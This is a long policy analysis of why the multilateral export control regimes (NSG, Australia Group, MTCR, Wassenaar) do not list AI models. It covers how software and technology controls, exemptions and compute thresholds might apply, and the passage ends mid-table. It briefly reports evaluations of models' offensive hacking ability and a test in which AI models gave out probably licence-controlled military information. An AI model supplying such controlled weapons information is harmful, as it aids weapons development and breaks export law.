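# Why multilateral export control regimes do not list AI models

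## The export control regimes and the AI models they do not name

Export controls are laws that require a company to obtain a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or information abroad. Many of these items are dual-use, meaning they have civilian uses as well as military or weapons uses. A machine tool that shapes parts for car engines can also shape parts for missiles, and a DNA synthesiser, which builds genetic material to order, can serve a vaccine laboratory or a biological weapons programme. Exporting either machine may require a licence. Four informal groups of states, called the multilateral export control regimes, agree on which of these items their members should control. As far as public documents show, none of their lists has an entry for an AI model.

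A list entry usually describes an item by technical parameters that an exporter can check. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers fermenters with an internal volume of 20 litres or more, and partly or entirely automated synthesisers designed to make continuous strands of nucleic acid longer than 0.5 kilobases (500 units of genetic code). It also covers some software, including programs for those synthesisers that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. It has no entry for AI models, whether general-purpose or trained on biological data. Machine tools fall under another regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members relaxed some of the controls on them in 2012, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit.

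### The four regimes

| Regime | Founded | Purpose | Members | Russia | China | Control lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | 1975 | Keep nuclear trade from contributing to nuclear weapons | 48 governments | Yes | Yes | Trigger List; Dual-Use List |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Impede the spread of chemical and biological weapons | 42 countries and the EU | No | No | Five common control lists: chemical weapons precursors; chemical manufacturing equipment; biological equipment; human and animal pathogens and toxins; plant pathogens |
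| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | 1987 | Limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction | 35 countries | Yes | No | Equipment, Software and Technology Annex |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 (agreed December 1995) | Prevent destabilising build-ups of conventional arms and related dual-use items | 42 countries | Yes | No | Munitions List; List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies |

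The oldest regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, grew out of meetings that the main suppliers began after a state without recognised nuclear weapons status exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The test showed that a buyer could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The group published its first guidelines in 1978. It added dual-use items only in 1992, after it emerged that a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had bought unlisted dual-use items for a secret weapons programme and used them to build items that were listed.

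The Australia Group has a similar history. United Nations investigators of chemical weapons use in the Iran–Iraq war found that precursor chemicals and equipment had come from several western states (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). In April 1985, Australia proposed that the countries with licensing rules align them, and 15 of those countries and the European Commission founded the group that year. Its members extended it to biological weapons in 1991. The G7 countries set up the MTCR in 1987 to deal with missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in 1992 its members extended it to missiles that could carry any weapon of mass destruction.

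From 1950 to March 1994, 17 mostly western states used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to keep militarily useful goods from communist countries. After the Cold War, its members negotiated a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 33 founders included Russia. Wassenaar describes itself as not directed against any state or group of states. It has the widest scope of the four regimes, with a dual-use list of more than 1,000 items in nine categories, including electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security. On subject matter alone, it would be the natural place for an entry on general-purpose AI models, and the Australia Group for models that design proteins or genomes.

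Russia belongs to every regime except the Australia Group, and China belongs only to the NSG. *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the country has "maintained contact" with the other three. China applied to join the MTCR in 2004. The members rejected the application over concerns that Chinese entities were still supplying sensitive technology to countries developing ballistic missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*.

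China's absence from three of the four regimes matters a good deal for AI. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity*, a study of AI export controls and national AI capability, that the United States and China together control about ninety per cent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced systems. The three regimes therefore lack one of the two main producers. Countries outside a regime can follow its lists voluntarily, as Albania and Montenegro formally committed to do with the Australia Group's in 2025. But a new Wassenaar entry on AI models would cover a Chinese developer's exports from China only if China chose to copy it.

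### How a list comes to bind an exporter

None of the regimes is based on a treaty. The MTCR calls itself an "informal political understanding" and has no provisions for verifying compliance. Wassenaar's decisions are "politically binding", so a state that ignores one may lose its partners' trust but does not break international law. The NSG uses the term participating governments instead of "members" because there is no treaty for them to join.

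All four regimes decide by consensus, so one determined objector can keep an item off a list. In the Australia Group, the chair's office can circulate a proposed change between meetings, and the change becomes group policy if nobody objects within a set period. Each government, however, decides on its own exporters' licence applications. Under the "no undercut" policies of the Australia Group and the MTCR, a government considering an export first consults a partner that has refused essentially the same one, but it can still approve the export.

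A regime's list binds exporters only when a government writes it into law. In May 2021, for example, Australia Group officials agreed at a virtual meeting to control certain software for nucleic acid synthesisers. The agreement did not apply to American companies until that October, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers controls on dual-use exports, added it to federal regulations through its *Commerce Control List* (2021) rule.

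In the EU, a single regulation does this for all member states. The European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) is "directly applicable in all Member States", so national parliaments do not have to pass it. It took effect in mid-November 2025. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) traces the changes to regime documents from 2024, the latest of them a Wassenaar list of 5 December. The new Wassenaar entries therefore applied to European exporters more than eleven months after the members had published them.

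Delays can be even longer for nuclear controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) announces changes to its lists every year, but the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the consolidated version only every three years, and each government chooses which to follow. A government that waits for the agency could have adopted a 2023 change as late as April 2026. New AI models appear every few months, so even an entry agreed promptly could describe models that developers had already replaced by the time it became law.

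### The parts of an AI model

A machine tool crosses a border in a crate. An AI model has several parts, and they can travel separately.

The most important part of an AI model is its weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine what it does. A training program repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, and usually retrain it for other purposes, without the developer's help.

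Source code is the human-readable text of the programs that train a model and run it once it is trained. The code for running a model is often fairly standard, and free versions exist for many models. Training code is more closely held, but it does not yield a working model on its own. A recipient who has the code but not the weights must repeat the training, and for the most advanced models the cost of training is multiplied by 2 to 3.5 each year, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

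Training data is the text, images, program code or laboratory measurements from which the model learned. Much of the data used to train general-purpose models comes from the public internet. Data in specialised fields can be scarcer, and a collection of measurements on dangerous pathogens might be more sensitive than a model trained on other data. Know-how is what the developer's staff have learned about choosing data, setting up a training run and fixing one that goes wrong. Staff share it in documents and video calls, and take it with them when they change jobs.

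The regimes' definitions cover some of these parts more clearly than others. In the Australia Group list, software means one or more programs, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. Technology means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, and it includes training, working knowledge and consulting services. Source code clearly counts as software and know-how can count as technology, although both must meet further tests before a control applies. Weights are harder to classify because they are numbers that a program reads, and lawyers could disagree about whether they are instructions, information or neither.

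### Three ways of supplying a model

A developer can send a model's weights to a particular customer, which runs the model on its own machines. This resembles an ordinary export because the recipient and its country can be identified, and a licensing officer can ask who the recipient is and what it wants the model for. The same kind of transfer happens, less visibly, when a developer copies weights to a data centre it rents abroad to serve customers there.

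A developer that releases an open-weight model posts its weights on the internet for anyone to download. The developer has no customer list for officials to examine and cannot recall the copies. The regimes generally exempt material in the public domain, which the Australia Group defines as software or technology made available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Whether an open-weight model meets that definition can depend on its licence, since some licences restrict who may use the weights.

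Most people who use commercial AI models do so through remote access. They send a question or a task over the internet and receive the model's output, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This is hard to fit within the Australia Group's definition of an export, an "actual shipment or transmission" of a controlled item out of the country, because the answers cross the border but the model does not. An answer could itself contain controlled technology, such as instructions for producing a listed item, but the control would then apply to the answer. A government can define exports more broadly in its own law.

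Remote access causes a similar difficulty with hardware. A company that cannot legally buy an advanced American chip may be able to rent time on one in a third country. In November 2026 the United States issued an interim rule to close that route. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, describes the rule using the current administration's name for AI. The rule concerns access to chips and servers, so it does not add AI models to a regime list, and no regime had to agree to it.

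### "Not named", "not controlled" and "cannot be controlled"

Three claims about AI models and export controls are easy to confuse: that the regimes' lists do not name the models, that governments do not control their export, and that governments could not control it if they tried.

The published record supports the first. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions changes concerning lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, among other things. The NSG's 2025 plenary changed an entry on turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand. The Australia Group (2026) discussed artificial intelligence at its plenary in June 2026, where participants "noted both its benefits and risks", but its chair's statement announces no control on it. These public summaries are short, and Wassenaar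 keeps its deliberations in strict confidence, so a member could have proposed an entry for AI models even though none has been announced.

A government can control exports of an AI model that no regime lists. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign nationals living in the United States. No regime listed the models. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The regimes also call for controls on some unlisted items. Since 2003 the MTCR has required its members to have catch-all controls, which apply to an unlisted item when the buyer may intend to use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction. The NSG adopted a comparable rule for nuclear explosive activities in 2004.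 In principle, such rules could apply to an AI model.

How far the third claim holds depends largely on how the developer supplies the model. Woodward and Rogoyski consider frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, hard to control through conventional legal tools such as export controls. The June order partly supports their view, because it was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans and allied governments. It also shows that a government can stop remote access at short notice when the developer is within its jurisdiction. Stopping remote access does not control a model whose weights have been published, and only a month later Moonshot announced Kimi K3 from a country where the American order had no force.

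The more capable the open model is, the more its release undercuts controls on closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that took 32 steps to complete, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. In ten attempts, it completed the attack once, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would probably have got less out of those models than these figures suggest. On this evidence, a government that withheld a closed model that summer was still denying foreign users capabilities they could not get by downloading an open one, though Woodward and Rogoyski judge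 that the gap is narrowing.

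## How a control list covers software and technology

A company that wants to send an AI model abroad has to check whether its country's control list covers the model, even though no entry names AI models. An entry can cover software or information either by describing it directly or by including anything closely enough connected to a listed machine, material or weapon. The second kind of entry is more likely to cover an AI model, and its scope depends on a few phrases that governments interpret differently.

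### The five lettered sections

Each subject category in Wassenaar's dual-use list has the same five sections, lettered A to E, and national lists follow that layout. Global Affairs Canada's *A Guide to Canada's Export Control List* (2024) shows how the sections fit together for composites, which are strong, light materials such as carbon fibre set in resin.

| Section | Contents | What it covers for composites |
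|---|---|---|
| A | Systems, equipment and components | Certain structures and laminates made from composites |
| B | Test, inspection and production equipment | Machines for producing those structures or their fibres |
| C | Materials | Carbon fibres above a set stiffness and strength for their weight |
| D | Software | Programs specially designed or modified to develop, produce or use the section B machines |
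| E | Technology | Information for developing or producing the listed structures, machines and fibres |

Sections A to C cover physical items, which an exporter can often check against a numerical limit. Sections D and E cover software and technology, mostly according to how they relate to items in the first three sections. For example, a program is listed because of the machine it is used with, and a set of instructions because of what it helps someone make.

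Military lists have separate entries for software and technology. The UK Government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) puts military software in ML21 and military technology in ML22, the same numbers the Wassenaar Munitions List uses.

In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Kolja Brockmann concluded that under these rules algorithms, training data and finished models could each count as software or as technology, and that many states are unclear about how to treat them. An exporter therefore has to check each item against both the software and the technology controls.

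### Does an entry describe the model?

The exporter first looks for an entry that describes the item itself, and some software has one. For example, the Canadian list covers programs that let an electronic device coordinate more than four axes of a machine tool at once, a criterion an engineer can check by counting the axes. Some entries for missile simulation and nucleic acid synthesis also describe software by what it does.

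Recent updates have not added a description of this kind for AI models. The EU's latest list took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a summary by a trade software company, mentions new entries for chipmaking equipment, special materials and aircraft engine technology. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) also reports the addition of some advanced computing chips. Neither account mentions an AI model. British ministers laid similar amendments before Parliament in November, with a planned start date of 1 December. Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), a trade blog's repost of the official notice, refers to "advanced computing technologies" but not to models.

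A few entries describe software only by its purpose, which makes it harder to rule out that they cover AI models. ML21 covers software for "determining the effects of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons", and the software need not be specially designed for that purpose. A general-purpose language model can estimate the effects of an explosion if a user asks. If "for" means "capable of", the entry covers the model, but it also covers a spreadsheet, so the narrower reading, "intended for", is more plausible.

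### Software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item

If no entry describes the model, the exporter checks whether it is software "specially designed or modified" for something on the list. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the version of the EU list that applied until November 2026, does not include the phrase among its defined terms, although it defines ordinary terms such as "aircraft" and "robot". The UK's military list does not define the phrase either.

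In Brockmann's working interpretation, software meets the test if, for example, it enables a specific function in a controlled item or helps the item reach specific technical parameters. Some states apply the test more strictly than others. Officials can disagree about whether to judge software by what its developer was trying to make or by what it does for the listed item.

For a narrow program, the two approaches usually give the same answer. Suppose a manufacturer trains a small model to set the tension and temperature of a listed machine that lays carbon fibre. The manufacturer built the model for that machine, and the machine works better with it. The approaches can give different answers for a chatbot that suggests similar settings when an operator asks. Its developer never thought about the machine, but good enough suggestions could have much the same effect.

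The words "or modified" matter for AI because developers often adapt an existing model instead of training a new one. Retraining a general model on examples from one listed machine would probably count as modifying it. Some entries omit those words, including a part of ML21 that covers only software "specially designed" both for military use and for command and intelligence applications. A company that retrained a commercial model for a military headquarters could argue that it had modified the software but not designed it. That argument would do little to help the company, because ML21 ends with a general entry for other software "specially designed or modified for military use".

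### Why a model useful for many weapons may be specially designed for none

The test is whether software was specially designed for a particular listed item. A language model might improve a radar's signal processing, suggest a binder for rocket fuel and correct the code that runs a machine tool. Its exporter would compare it with each item in turn and find that it was not specially designed for any of them, because the developer trained it on general text and program code and the same weights produce all three kinds of help.

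The lists have no step at which an official adds up the help a model gives across all the items on them. A model that gives substantial help with two hundred listed items may therefore not need a licence, even though a program that does one small job for one listed machine can need one. The reason is at least partly historical. When engineers wrote a separate program for each machine, a program's purpose was a reasonable guide to the harm it could do, but it is not for a general-purpose model.

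A government that looked only at effects when deciding what to control would have difficulty excluding compilers, spreadsheets and search engines, all of which help people develop listed items. Brockmann sees the same problem with AI because controls could not cover every transfer of widely applicable models and training data without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

The argument against the exporter is stronger when a developer has deliberately trained a model in a sensitive skill. ML21 covers software specially designed or modified for military "offensive cyber operations". A developer that trains a model on hacking exercises can say it wanted a tool for finding and fixing security flaws, and many customers would use it for that. If the developer then retrains the model for an army's cyber unit, it largely loses that defence. For models between these two cases, the outcome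 depends on how much weight an official gives to the training data, the marketing and the customers.

### Technology "required" for a listed item

An exporter that rules out the software entries still has to check the technology controls. The General Technology Note applies to nine of the EU list's ten categories (nuclear items have their own note). It controls technology "which is 'required' for the 'development', 'production' or 'use' of goods" in those categories. "Development" includes design research, design analysis and the testing of prototypes.

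Unlike "specially designed", "required" has a definition. It covers only the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or extending" the performance, characteristics or functions that the list controls. If a manual for a listed laser has one chapter on reaching the controlled power level and ten on wiring and safety, only the chapter on power is "required".

A model's weights may not count as technology. In the EU list, technology can take the form of technical data, such as blueprints, diagrams, models, formulae, algorithms and tables. The position of "models" between diagrams and formulae suggests that the drafters meant engineering models. Brockmann nevertheless thinks technical data could conceivably include trained AI models. One objection is that an engineer can read a blueprint but learns nothing from reading billions of weights. But a file of measurements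 can be technical data even if nobody reads it number by number.

If the weights do count as technology, the exporter must identify the portion that is peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. Training spreads what a model learns across its weights, so nobody can readily remove the part that concerns a listed laser and export the rest. An official could treat the whole file as required because it contains the relevant part, or treat none of it as required because no identifiable portion meets the definition. The note adds that required technology "remains under control even when applicable to non-controlled goods". An exporter therefore cannot avoid control merely by showing that a model has civilian uses, but the official still has to show that the model meets the definition.

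Brockmann suggests assessing the ingredients of a model at each stage of development. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many applications that they would usually fail the "required" test, even if the finished model that uses them needs a licence. Training data is more revealing because developers select, label and reduce raw data to get the results they want, and those choices can show what the model is for. Ten thousand thermal images of armoured vehicles, labelled by type and viewing angle, have far fewer uses than a million photographs of traffic. Training data is weaker evidence when developers use large unlabelled collections, as they often do in the early training of language models.

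National definitions also differ in ways that affect AI. The EU list treats source code as software, because its definition of a program includes instructions "convertible into" executable form. The UK's military list treats source code as technology. A British company exporting the source code of a military AI program would therefore apply the "required" test, but if it exported the compiled program, it would check whether the program was specially designed or modified.

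### The exemptions

An item that fits an entry may still be exempt. The General Software Note exempts some software and the General Technology Note exempts some information, on different grounds.

| Ground for exemption | Software | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-market sale | Yes, except information security software | No |
| In the public domain | Yes | Yes |
| Basic scientific research | No | Yes |
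| Minimum information for a patent application | No | Yes |
| Minimum needed to install, run, maintain or repair an item with an export licence | Yes, as compiled code, except information security software | Yes, with four specific exceptions |

The wording of both notes comes from the EU's November 2025 text. AEB reports that the 2026 update changed some technical definitions but mentions no change to either note.

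The mass-market exemption covers software that the public can buy "from stock at retail selling points, without restriction", including online, and that is "designed for installation by the user without further substantial support by the supplier". A photo-editing program with a built-in AI model would probably qualify, but a very large model that needs a data centre and a team of engineers probably would not, even if anyone could buy it.

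The EU list's public-domain exemption uses the Australia Group's test, "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and disregards copyright restrictions. The exemption overrides the software entries in the nine non-nuclear categories, so even a program specially designed for a listed machine can be exempt. The separate note for nuclear software has no such exemption, so publishing that software does not free it from control, although publishing nuclear technology does.

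The exemption for basic scientific research covers work to learn about fundamental principles that is "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". A physicist's findings about turbulence could qualify. The exemption does not apply to software, so a research group that sends a trained model to colleagues abroad can rely on it only if the weights count as technology.

The exporter has to work through these steps itself, at least at first, and some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters. Mistakes can easily go unnoticed because models and data almost always travel electronically, and according to Brockmann, officials need specialised audits and digital forensics to detect and prove violations. The three cases below apply the steps to different models and ways of supplying them. They cover only the lists, and an unlisted model can still need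 a licence because of its end use.

### A general-purpose language model served remotely

Suppose a developer sells foreign subscribers access to a language model and keeps the weights on its own servers in its home country. No entry on the lists describes the model. The developer did not design it for a listed item, so the software controls do not apply if officials judge it by its purpose. As technology, the model may contain much information about listed goods, but nobody can identify a portion that is peculiarly responsible for their performance. The lists therefore most likely do not cover the model.

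This result depends on the narrow reading of both tests. If a government judged the model by its effects and decided that it fitted an entry, the exemptions would probably not apply. Subscribers do not install the model themselves, so it does not meet the second condition for mass-market software, and private weights are not in the public domain. The developer could then argue only that the weights never left the country.

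The model's answers leave the country, so they need their own classification. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that American export law already covers answers containing controlled information, because the law defines such information by its content, regardless of who or what produced it.

The article reports a test that the Law Reform Institute ran with help from an expert in US arms export rules. The testers asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably need a licence in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the test does not show how useful the information would be to a weapons maker. They also did not try to get around the models' safeguards, so a determined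 user might have obtained more.

Much of what a model tells its users is already public and therefore exempt. The dispute is over answers that combine public facts into something new. A developer could argue that these are exempt too, because every fact came from a published source. But Just Security argues that a model can produce a design nobody has published, and that sending it to one user does not publish it. The EU definition seems to support this view, since it depends on whether someone has made the technology itself available, and a new design can be more specific than any of its sources. But an official applying the rule would have to compare the answer with everything already published.

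It is also unclear who counts as the exporter of a model's answer. The user requests the answer but is also its recipient. The article considers the company that developed and runs the model the most defensible choice, because that company decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. US civil penalties do not depend on intent, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model. The company would also need to know its users' locations and nationalities, which users can lie about. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada but be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. When the article appeared, the US agencies had issued no authoritative guidance on these questions.

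### The same model with published weights

If the developer posts the model's weights on a public website, the first three steps give the same results as before, because publication does not change what the developer designed the model to do. Foreign users can then obtain the weights, so the developer can no longer argue that the model stays in the country. But the developer can use the public-domain exemption, which would probably protect it even if a government read the earlier tests broadly.

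A licence that lets anyone copy and share the weights for any purpose clearly qualifies for the exemption. It is less certain whether a licence that bans military use qualifies, although read literally it restricts use, not dissemination. A licence that forbids users to pass the weights to certain companies or countries does restrict dissemination. The developer could argue that this term is only a condition of its copyright permission, and that the EU definition disregards copyright restrictions. An official could answer that almost any licence would then qualify, and the words "without restrictions" would have little effect.

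It is also unclear when the exemption starts to apply. The definition covers software that someone "has" made available, which is not the case until the upload finishes. If the website's servers are abroad, the EU text does not settle whether the upload is an export of unpublished software or the act that puts it in the public domain. More clearly, a developer cannot use the exemption for a copy that it sends privately to one foreign customer a week before publication.

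The exemption makes sense for a textbook, since a licence requirement would achieve little once anyone can buy a copy. The result is odd for a powerful model, because a developer might need a licence to send a specialised model to one known customer but would not need one once it had made the model public.

### A model trained on proprietary data to run one military system

A defence company has built a robot to clear mines under fire. Entry ML17 of the UK list covers robots "specially designed for military use". The company records hundreds of trials, has its engineers label the recordings, and trains a model that turns the robot's camera images into movements. It then wants to send the model alone to a foreign army that already owns several of the robots.

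No entry describes the model, but ML21 covers software specially designed or modified for the operation of listed equipment. The company designed the model for this robot, and the robot depends on it, so the purpose and effect readings give the same result. Brockmann expects such cases to be easier than most because many arms producers collect and label their own training data or pay someone to make a private set. The records of that work show what the model is for.

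The company might object that weights are numbers, not programs. The weights would then have to be assessed under ML22, which covers technology required to operate listed equipment or software. The company has a somewhat better argument there, because the robot is listed for its military design rather than for a particular speed or strength, so the entry sets no figure for the model to achieve. The company could say that the relevant function is walking over rough ground, which civilian robots also do. An official would probably say that it is clearing mines in combat, for which the model is plainly responsible, so the company would need a licence under either entry.

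The exemptions do not remove the model from control, because the company does not sell it at retail, has not published it, and trained it for a practical purpose. The EU's two general notes would not apply in any case, because they cover dual-use categories. The UK's exceptions for military technology are in separate articles of its export control law. The company could not avoid control by adapting the model to an ordinary commercial robot, because ML21 also covers software that enables unlisted equipment to perform the military functions of listed equipment.

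It is less certain whether the list covers the parts that went into the model. If the company started from an open-weight model, the original remains in the public domain, but the retrained version counts as modified and needs a licence. Standard training code would probably fail the "required" test. The labelled recordings are a closer case because they could be technology required to develop listed software. ML22 covers such technology, but some other entries, such as the Canadian technology entry for composites, do not. ML17 also lists military "libraries", meaning collections of technical information "reference to which may enhance the performance" of a system. That definition fits a database of mine types that the robot consults as it works, but it fits training recordings less well because a trained model no longer refers to them.

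## What the Wassenaar Arrangement requires before it lists an item

Exporters could classify AI models more easily if a control list had a specific entry for them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the broadest of the four regimes, publishes the criteria its members use to choose dual-use items. AI models meet some of these criteria better than others, and the hardest for them to meet is the requirement for a clear and objective description of the item.

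In late November 2026, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page still showed a corrected version of the December 2025 list as current. Members adopt changes at an annual plenary, and the next was due in December 2026.

### The entries nearest to AI

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) has a separate category for computers. That category contains neither the phrase "artificial intelligence" nor the word "model". "Neural" occurs there only in connection with "neural computers", which the list defines by their "hardware capability" to adjust the weights and number of connections between many computing components. An ordinary AI chip instead stores a model's weights in memory as numbers, which a program changes during training. The electronics category has an entry for neural network integrated circuits, but these are also hardware.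 The public summary of the 2025 changes mentions no changes to the computer entries.

Even if a machine did count as a neural computer, a model that merely runs on it would fall outside the related software entry, which covers only programs specially designed or modified to develop or produce such computers.

The list covers most other computers by speed. A computer needs a licence if its "adjusted peak performance" exceeds 70 weighted teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second). To find the figure, an exporter multiplies each processor's peak rate by 0.9 for a vector processor (one that works on whole rows of numbers at once) or 0.3 for any other kind, then adds up the results. Only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long count. Scientific simulations often need that precision, but AI models mostly run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

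Suppose a computer has one vector processor that performs 60 trillion 64-bit calculations a second and 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones. Its score is 0.9 × 60, or 54, which is below the limit. If the manufacturer replaced the 64-bit circuits with more 8-bit ones, the computer would run AI models better, but its score would fall to zero. Two of the original processors sharing memory would score 108 and need a licence, but the exporter does not add together the scores of machines that communicate over a local network. A separate entry covers some equipment for linking computers at high speed.

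The controls on chip technology have a similar gap. They cover information for developing certain processor cores that perform more than eight 16-bit "multiply-accumulate" operations per cycle. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and neural networks consist largely of these operations. The criterion applies only to fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, and it excludes whole-number formats. The two alternative criteria cover floating-point numbers, whose point can move, but apply only to numbers of 32 bits or more. A core built for 8-bit whole numbers and 16-bit floating-point numbers could therefore fall outside all three criteria.

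Two software entries come closer to covering a model. One covers programs specially designed to develop chips with gate-all-around transistors, an advanced design in which the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel. The program must also be specially designed either to turn a circuit description into a physical layout or to optimise power or timing. The entry specifies the task but not the method, so a company that trained a model to lay out these chips could need a licence to export it. The other entry concerns "intrusion software", and its history shows how difficult it can be to control a kind of program without also controlling research on it.

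### The selection criteria

The members' predecessors at the negotiating table adopted the criteria in 1994, before the regime existed, and the members amended them in 2004 and 2005. As the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) sets them out, a dual-use item should first be a "major or key" element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. A footnote ties those capabilities to the Munitions List. The members should then evaluate the item against four further criteria:

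- its availability outside the participating states;
- their ability to control its export effectively;
- their ability to specify it clearly and objectively;
- whether another regime already controls it.

The document does not rank the four criteria or make any of them a strict condition. A government can therefore propose an item that does badly on one of them, although any other member can cite that weakness in an objection.

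Whether an AI model is a key element of a military capability depends on the model. A model that guides a drone to its target clearly is. A general-purpose model might help an army plan supplies and write software, but it would help a civilian business in the same way. Wassenaar members remove items that lose their military value, as they did in 2025 with entries for certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and lighting systems. A government proposing an entry for general-purpose models would have to show that they make a substantial difference to weapons or military operations, beyond speeding up office work.

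If general-purpose models were listed, exporters would not necessarily have to apply for a separate licence for every customer. The regime's guidelines allow general licences, under which an exporter can send unlimited quantities of an item to a specified group of countries as long as it keeps records. The regime has stricter tiers for sensitive and very sensitive items, but the criteria for the sensitive tier exclude "general commercially applied materials or components". A commercial language model would therefore fit more naturally in the basic tier.

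### Availability, control and overlap

The availability criterion counts against any entry that would cover models already available from China, which is outside the regime. Anyone can download the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example. If members required licences for models of similar ability, their companies would face paperwork and lose sales, and foreign buyers would use the Chinese model instead.

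Members could limit the entry to more capable models. In the July 2026 hacking tests, the leading American models got much further than Kimi K3, so an entry that covered only the American models would have met the criterion at the time. The entry would have stopped meeting the criterion once a Chinese developer released a model of similar strength. Foreign competitors can also catch up with a listed machine tool, but they may need years to build the factories and skills to do so.

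The criterion concerns only supply from outside the regime. If a French company published a model's weights, the model would be available worldwide, but it would still come from a participating state. That case falls under the second criterion, which is whether members can control exports effectively.

Closed models meet that criterion fairly well. Few companies can train the most advanced ones, the weights are kept on guarded servers, and a government can find the people who control access. The American order of June 2026 took effect quickly for that reason. Members also accepted long ago that they could control exports that involve no physical shipment, and in 2006 they adopted guidance on intangible transfers such as emails and downloads.

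Some of the usual methods of enforcing export controls do not work for a file of model weights. The regime's advice on enforcement includes visiting a customer to check that an exported item arrived and is where it should be. An inspector can see that a machine tool is still in the factory that bought it, but a visit cannot show that nobody has copied a set of weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, there is no customer to visit. A control list entry could still require a developer to get a licence before publishing, but only if members changed the public-domain exemption or wrote an exception to it.

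In the Oxford thesis *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, Evans (2009) identifies three assumptions behind international export controls: that governments know whom to direct them against, can control transfers, and can define the items. Evans argues that intangible transfers call into question whether governments can keep a technology from others. Closed AI model weights suggest that governments sometimes can, at least until someone steals or publishes the weights.

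AI models should easily meet the fourth criterion, because no other regime is known to list them and a Wassenaar entry would therefore not duplicate one. If the Australia Group later listed models that design toxins, Wassenaar would normally leave those models to it, but a footnote allows Wassenaar to cover them too where the regimes' concerns differ. Members could therefore divide AI models between the regimes, with Wassenaar covering general-purpose models and models for conventional weapons.

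### What would a clear and objective specification look like?

Evans writes that COCOM, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, at first listed many technologies by name and later moved towards technical parameters. Wassenaar's drafting guidelines disallow subjective controls. An entry for "highly capable AI models" would break this rule because two honest exporters could read it differently.

Even a numerical limit has to be revised over time, as the limit for computers has been. Governments have measured computer performance in megabits per second, then in millions of theoretical operations per second, and now in weighted teraflops. When Wassenaar adopted the current measure in the mid-2000s, it set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops. By December 2022 the limit had risen to 70, about 93 times as high, because ordinary commercial machines kept exceeding the old one. For AI models, members would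 have to choose both a measure and a limit.

#### Training compute

The most obvious candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a single number that the developer can estimate before training begins. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

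If an entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, this one would fall just below the limit. Training it on another ten trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶ and make the model a listed item, though what it could do might not change much. An official who had only the weights could count them but could not tell how many tokens the developer had used, so checking the total would require the developer's records.

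A bigger difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability after *t* years is the original amount divided by 6ᵗ. The table applies this to a model that needs exactly 10²⁶ operations when members agree on the entry.

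| Time since agreement | Operations needed for the same capability | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 100% |
| 6 months | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 41% |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 17% |
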